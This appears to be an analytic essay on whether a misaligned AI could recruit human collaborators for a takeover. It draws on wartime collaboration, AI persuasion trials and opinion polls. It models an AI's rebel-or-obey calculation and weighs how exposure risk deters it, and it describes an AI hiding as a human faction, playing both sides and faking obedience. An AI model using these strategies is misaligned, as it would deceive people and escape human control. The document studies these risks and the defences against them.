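Many of those most worried about AI think human allies would make little difference. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The book's first premise, according to The Argument's review *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, is that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, writes that once every country depended on a fully automated military, taking over the world would be "trivial" for AI systems that wanted to.

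Sheer numbers might have a similar effect even if each system were no cleverer than a person. Suppose that training such a system takes $10^{30}$ computing operations and that running one copy takes $10^{14}$ operations a second. The same amount of computing would then run the system for

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 300 million years. That is equivalent to 300 million copies working for one year, about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. Both inputs are guesses that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The argument also leaves some room for human helpers early on, because people own the computers and can switch them off. It makes allies a temporary need rather than no need at all.

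The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2025 that the literature on AI takeover has relied too heavily on cases where takeover is easy. An AI that is almost certain to succeed can ignore the consequences of failing. It also has so many routes to power that it can avoid any it would rather not take. If success is uncertain, it has to compare the attempt with its best acceptable alternative, like an employee who is thinking about stealing from her company but might be caught.

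The invented figures used earlier for a minority's leaders can also illustrate how human allies affect an AI's decision to rebel. Suppose the AI values success at 100, failure at −60 and continued obedience at 40, so that it rebels only if its chance of success is above 62.5 per cent. Alone, it has a 50 per cent chance, so it obeys. Human allies would raise the chance to 80 per cent and the expected value of rebellion to 68, but the AI has to approach them first. If there is a 30 per cent chance that somebody it approaches reports it and so ruins the attempt, its overall chance of success falls to 56 per cent. The expected value of rebellion is then about 30, so the AI still obeys.

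On these figures, a risk of exposure above about 22 per cent deters the AI. Human allies therefore matter most to an AI of middling strength, which is also the most vulnerable to people who refuse and tell others.

A misaligned AI might find other AI systems more convenient partners than human movements. Carlsmith is more hopeful about preventing any single AI from becoming overwhelmingly strong than about avoiding a world that several AIs could take over together. A human movement would add little to such a coalition except manpower and legal standing.

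How long an AI would need those bodies is disputed. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed watching for the point at which AI systems could survive and grow without any people, with machines running the mines, power stations and chip factories as well as the software. She thought it plausible that this would happen within five to ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a later debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra considers it more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty.

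They also disagree about the period before that. Cotra thinks a civilisation of AIs might get by with only thousands of people doing the remaining physical jobs, while Lee thinks it would need tens of millions because the jobs are scattered. Even if a robot can do 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there to do the rest.

If Lee's estimate is right, people would have a good deal of power to refuse, but an AI would not necessarily need tens of millions of allies. Few of the Belgian railwaymen who ran trains under German control had chosen Germany's side. An AI would need committed helpers mainly to gain that kind of control, and could then rely on people who just wanted to keep their jobs or stay alive.

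### Whether people would agree

Civil wars divide people because some expect to gain. An AI takeover might leave nearly everyone worse off, which would give both sides of an old quarrel a reason to stop the takeover. Patel hoped that not even China or Russia would accept a bargain with such an AI, and Lee hoped that people would not tolerate taking orders from an AI through an earpiece.

History gives this hope only moderate support. The Tlaxcalans first saw Europeans in 1519, and within weeks they preferred them to an enemy they knew. The Breton nationalist Alan Heusaff later said that his comrades would have worked with the devil to be rid of the French. People in a bitter dispute may see the newcomer as the smaller threat, or may not think of it as a threat until the dispute is over.

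Advance warning seems to help, and people today have the advantage of having read about Cortés. When American warships arrived in 1853 to force Japan to open its ports, the Japanese government had already heard from the Dutch that they were coming. No Japanese ruler was taken hostage, as the Aztec and Inca emperors had been, and Japan escaped conquest.

An AI's promises would also raise the commitment problem that Pavelić faced over Dalmatia, since after winning it would have little reason to reward anyone. Shulman answers that a very powerful AI might need almost none of its resources to treat its allies well, and that it could deliver some benefits at once, where people could check them. But this depends on the AI's goals, because if they could absorb any amount of land and energy, even a modest share for its allies would be a real loss.

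Doubts about the reward may not deter the people most likely to accept a misaligned AI's offer. Most of the minorities and separatist movements that worked for Germany did so without a promised reward, because no other power would take up their cause.

Governments and companies could also make offers of their own. An AI that expected to get little from a rebellion might do better by exposing the other conspirators in return for a reward. Humans have an advantage in making such offers because they have courts and a reputation for keeping contracts, which an illegal conspiracy lacks. This advantage is limited, however, because AI systems have no legal standing. A court that would hold a company to its promise to a customer would not hold it to its promise to an AI.

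### The wartime conditions and the AI case

Grievance is the easiest for an AI to find of the conditions that helped Germany recruit allies. Every large country contains people who think their government has wronged them, and a backer can use a complaint without sharing it. In the 1930s, though, grievance alone made people sympathetic or sullen far more often than it led them to serve Germany. Some grievances would also work against an AI. A worker who has lost a job to automation has a complaint against the state that allowed it, but is unlikely to turn to an AI for help.

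The second condition, a backer that looks likely to win, is harder to meet at the right time. Most members of Henlein's party joined only after Germany had taken Austria, when Germany hardly needed them. An AI would probably have the same problem. Few people would risk anything for it while it was weak, and by the time it was visibly winning, it could do without most of them. Cortés partly avoided this problem. Kokotajlo notes that the Spaniards' claim to represent a large state may have been crucial in getting people to listen to them.

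Shared belief drew Olier Mordrel to Germany before Germany had anything to offer him. Similarly, some people already feel a loyalty to AI that has nothing to do with a political dispute. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe people who would see thinking machines as humanity's children and would hate to see them enslaved. Both say they feel this way themselves, yet they are among the strongest opponents of building superintelligent AI. Sympathy for AI systems is therefore a poor guide to who would help one seize power. A few people say they would accept a future in which AIs came to own nearly everything, but usually only if it happened peacefully and lawfully. Neither sympathy nor acceptance amounts to sharing a misaligned AI's goals, which humans might find meaningless.

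Germany also needed an organisation to deal with, which it found in the OUN but not in the Soviet Ukrainian villages that had suffered the famine. An AI could depend less on finding an organised party because it can hold millions of conversations at once. But many separate contacts are still a weak substitute for an organisation, because scattered individuals don't control town halls or command guards, and each one adds to the risk that someone will go to the police.

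Demand for helpers may be the most important condition, because it determines which helpers an AI would choose. Germany preferred Vichy to the Breton nationalists, and an AI that could win over a government, an army or a large company would have equally little use for a small separatist movement. An AI looking for allies along existing divisions would probably gain more from divisions between rival states than from those within them, as Shulman's example of a lagging power suggests.

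### Where the comparison fails

Among the wartime movements, only the Sudeten Germans had a kin state to join, so an AI's lack of a kin group would not have deterred most of them. But the Sudeten Germans could see how people lived in Germany, and even the Flemings remembered an earlier German occupation. No AI governs a country today, so an AI's allies would have to guess what its rule would be like.

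An AI backer might also hide. Germany often paid its friends in secret, but the leaders who took the money knew where it came from. Patel pointed out that an AI could pretend to be a human group, and its helpers would then believe they were serving an ordinary faction. A general human readiness to unite against a machine would be no protection in that case. These helpers would not be collaborators in the wartime sense, because they would not be serving the AI deliberately. But a hidden AI cannot attract followers by looking like the winner, and it may lose the ones it has when they find out.

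Germany could not easily support both sides of a dispute. It had to choose openly between Pavelić and Mussolini over Dalmatia, and the rival Flemish groups it backed knew about each other. An AI could deal with two enemies without either knowing, and so benefit whichever of them won. But its promises to them would contradict each other, and it would be in trouble if the two sides compared them. Its copies might also disagree with each other. Carlsmith notes that each could want power for itself, as the clones of a selfish person would.

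The last difference favours the state. The Czechoslovak government had no power over the German government that was directing Henlein, so it could only bargain with his party or arrest its members. A misaligned AI would run on computers in some country, usually controlled by a company that has to obey the law. A government that discovered the alliance early enough could shut down the AI without acting against its human allies.

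## What is known about AI persuasion and human support for AI

Researchers have not tested whether people would help an AI against their own government. They have measured how far chatbots can shift opinions and whether chatbots can get people to act. Pollsters have asked people whether they would hand power to AI and whether they fear it.

### Trials of persuasion

The newest trials compare chatbots with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and then rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The skilled persuaders included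 debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had three weeks to prepare. The best persuaders in each skilled group won up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional charity canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
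| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true, and participants could barely tell when their partner had been inaccurate.

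Most of the effect faded. In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 of the participants again, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science that December. They tested 19 AI models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues, and found an average shift of 9.4 points. In a follow-up with one model, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month. If 40 per cent had survived each further month, only a ten-thousandth would have been left after ten months, but the 2026 trials found about 15 per cent. Most of the fading therefore seems to happen early, while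 a small part of the change lasts much longer. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues.

Fact-checking rated 81 per cent of the AI's claims as accurate overall, but nearly 30 per cent of the claims in the most persuasive versions were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in the average version. Telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem more like a by-product of making many claims than the reason people changed their minds.

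AI can also change opinions about politicians. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland for *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in Nature. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). Opposing voters in Canada and Poland shifted by around 10 points. The US effect may have been smaller because many Americans had made up their minds about Trump years earlier. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so a warning does not fully protect people.

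### From an opinion to an act

Changing an opinion in a survey is very different from betraying one's state. Participants in these trials changed a rating in private and risked nothing, whereas a collaborator risks prison and the hatred of neighbours for months or years. Researchers could not ethically ask people to take a similar risk.

The closest evidence is about much smaller acts. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. People counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

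The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The AI gained signatures mainly from people who already supported the petition, while the opinions it changed were mainly those of people who had not supported it. This supports the view that an AI could find allies along existing divisions. It could look for people who already believed in a cause but had never acted on it, without having to convert anyone.

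But the effect seems to shrink as an act becomes more tedious. In the first experiment, people could also click a screen up to 100 times to raise money for the organisation behind the petition. The AI got them to click only 2.3 more times on average, and that result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions.

In the charity canvassers' trial, the AI got people to give about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than the comparison group gave, while the canvassers got them to give about 7 pence more. In this trial too, neither had a detectable effect about four and a half months later, when people made a new decision about giving.

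A small average shift could still matter, because an AI might need only a few helpers. Suppose, as an invented example, that a million people rate their agreement with a rebellion from 0 to 100. Their answers follow a normal distribution with a mean of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of 15, and only people above 85 would help the rebels. The share who would help is

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{85-\mu}{15}\right),$$

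where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the mean is 40, about 1,350 people would help. A shift of 10 points raises the number to about 9,800, a sevenfold increase, although more than 99 per cent of people would still refuse. If the shift then fades to 1.9 points, about 2,000 helpers remain.

The example assumes that committed people change their opinions as much as everyone else and that people act on their opinions. The petition experiments cast doubt on the second assumption. In the follow-up surveys from the persuasion trials, the effect on opinions had mostly worn off, which suggests that an AI would have to keep talking to its recruits.

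### People who want AI to succeed humanity

Successionists need no persuading, since they already argue that AI should eventually take humanity's place, or at least that nobody should try to prevent it. In *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, Samuel (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 about creating a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing. The organiser, Dan Faggella, replied that Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

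A Wall Street Journal essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* likewise calls this a niche position in the AI world, but one with influential believers. It names Google co-founder Larry Page and Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest award in computer science. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* reports that Sutton compares creating AI to having children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a disobedient child.

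Where successionists work may matter more than how many there are. An engineer with access to a company's computers could do more for a misaligned AI than thousands of sympathisers elsewhere. But successionists who want a worthy successor have a reason to oppose an AI that falls short, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some successionists explicitly reject human suffering and destruction. They would have to judge whether a particular AI was worthy, and an AI seeking their help would have a strong incentive to appear so.

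Other people are loyal to a particular model and have no theory about humanity's future. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a friend or a creative partner, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. Asking a company to bring back a product is very different from helping an AI against a government. Still, attachment could remove one of the main limits on AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long political discussions with an AI, but someone who talks to the same model every evening already spends that time with it. The persuasion trials paid people to hold short conversations and did not test how persuasive a trusted companion could be.

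### How common support for AI rule is

Pollsters do not appear to have asked the public directly whether AI should replace humanity. The closest question comes from Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), a poll of 1,496 likely American voters under 40 run with the free-market Heartland Institute. In it, 41 per cent said they would support taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI control most public policy, and some 35 per cent would let an AI control the world's largest militaries.

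The wording probably raised both figures. Rasmussen introduced the first question by saying that many Americans were unhappy with their government, and the second by saying that the purpose was to reduce deaths in war. Heartland's Donald Kendal told The Washington Times (2025) that young voters feel the current system is failing them. That would explain the support as a result of grievance, but the poll cannot test this explanation because Rasmussen mentioned discontent in the question.

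Other evidence suggests young Americans are not especially fond of AI. In a survey by Bentley University and Gallup, nearly half of those aged 18 to 29 thought AI does more harm than good, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Agreeing that a government might lawfully hand decisions to an AI is also a much smaller step than helping an AI take them by force, so it may be better evidence of who would decline to resist than of who would join.

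Sympathy for AI systems seems to be widespread but weak. Americans surveyed in 2023 for *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) tended to favour basic protections for AIs that could feel, but generally did not say they would consider joining a demonstration against the mistreatment of such AIs.

This could change if people come to believe that AI systems are conscious. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median expert forecast was a 37.5 per cent chance that the rights of such systems would become one of the five most contentious issues in American politics. The forecasts varied enormously, so the figure shows little more than that many experts take the possibility seriously. If they are right, AI would no longer have to rely on older disputes, because there would be a political movement dedicated to helping it.

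### Public fear of AI

Far more people fear AI than want it to rule them. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86 per cent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The following week, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an Associated Press poll in which about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

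Pew Research Center (2026) also found in June that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the spread of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18 to 9 per cent.

These results favour the view that people would unite against a hostile AI, but fear of AI does not yet rank high among people's political concerns. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters discussed in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI among their two most important issues.

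In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent of respondents said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Someone who fears an opponent armed with AI more than AI itself has a reason to accept an AI's help against that opponent.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States, which Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* places among the countries more pessimistic about AI. An AI seeking human helpers could look wherever people are least wary of it.

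For a conspiracy, the number of people who would report an approach may matter more than the number who are worried. In the earlier invented example of an AI of middling strength, a risk of exposure above about 22 per cent was enough to deter it. If each person it approaches has a chance $r$ of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ people does so is

$$1-(1-r)^n.$$

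If one person in ten would report the AI, it can approach only two people before the risk becomes too great. If one in a hundred would report it, it can approach no more than 24 people. Polls do not measure the reporting rate $r$, and people who are worried about AI in general might still keep quiet about a chatbot they liked. The calculation also assumes that the AI reveals what it is and what it wants.

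### Influence campaigns and defences

A hidden AI would avoid that problem. People have already run covert campaigns of this kind without AI. In May 2016, workers at a Russian company in St Petersburg used two fake Facebook groups, one of Texan patriots and one of American Muslims, to call opposing rallies outside an Islamic centre in Houston on the same day. Dozens of people came, unaware that the same foreigners had invited both sides. The case shows that a hidden outsider can work on both sides of a dispute at once, but the people who came only had to spend an afternoon at a rally.

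AI makes such conversations cheaper. American political campaigns are using it to text with voters, sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). In a disputed experiment in 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in an online debating forum, some under invented identities. The forum's members found out only after the researchers told its moderators.

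In the large Science study, giving the AI personal information about its listeners added less than half a point to its persuasive effect on average. This somewhat eases the common fear that AI will exploit each person's particular resentments. But the study measured agreement with policies, not hostility between groups, so the result might differ for old ethnic or national grievances.

In the same study, however, extra training made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, so companies' safeguards on their best models would not stop everyone from running such a campaign.

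Labelling AI messages has so far not made them less persuasive, as Hackenburg and colleagues note in their study of the debaters. They expect better protection from identity checks, which could stop an AI from reaching people at all, and from the training and oversight of the models. Limiting the speed and length of an AI's replies would remove its advantage over a champion debater in any one conversation, but the AI could still hold millions of conversations at once.

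Most of these defences assume that a person is misusing an AI that otherwise does what its makers intend. Training a model to refuse to manipulate people is less useful if the model is misaligned, because it may have learned to appear obedient. Identity checks and access limits do not depend on the model's good behaviour, provided somebody else controls them.
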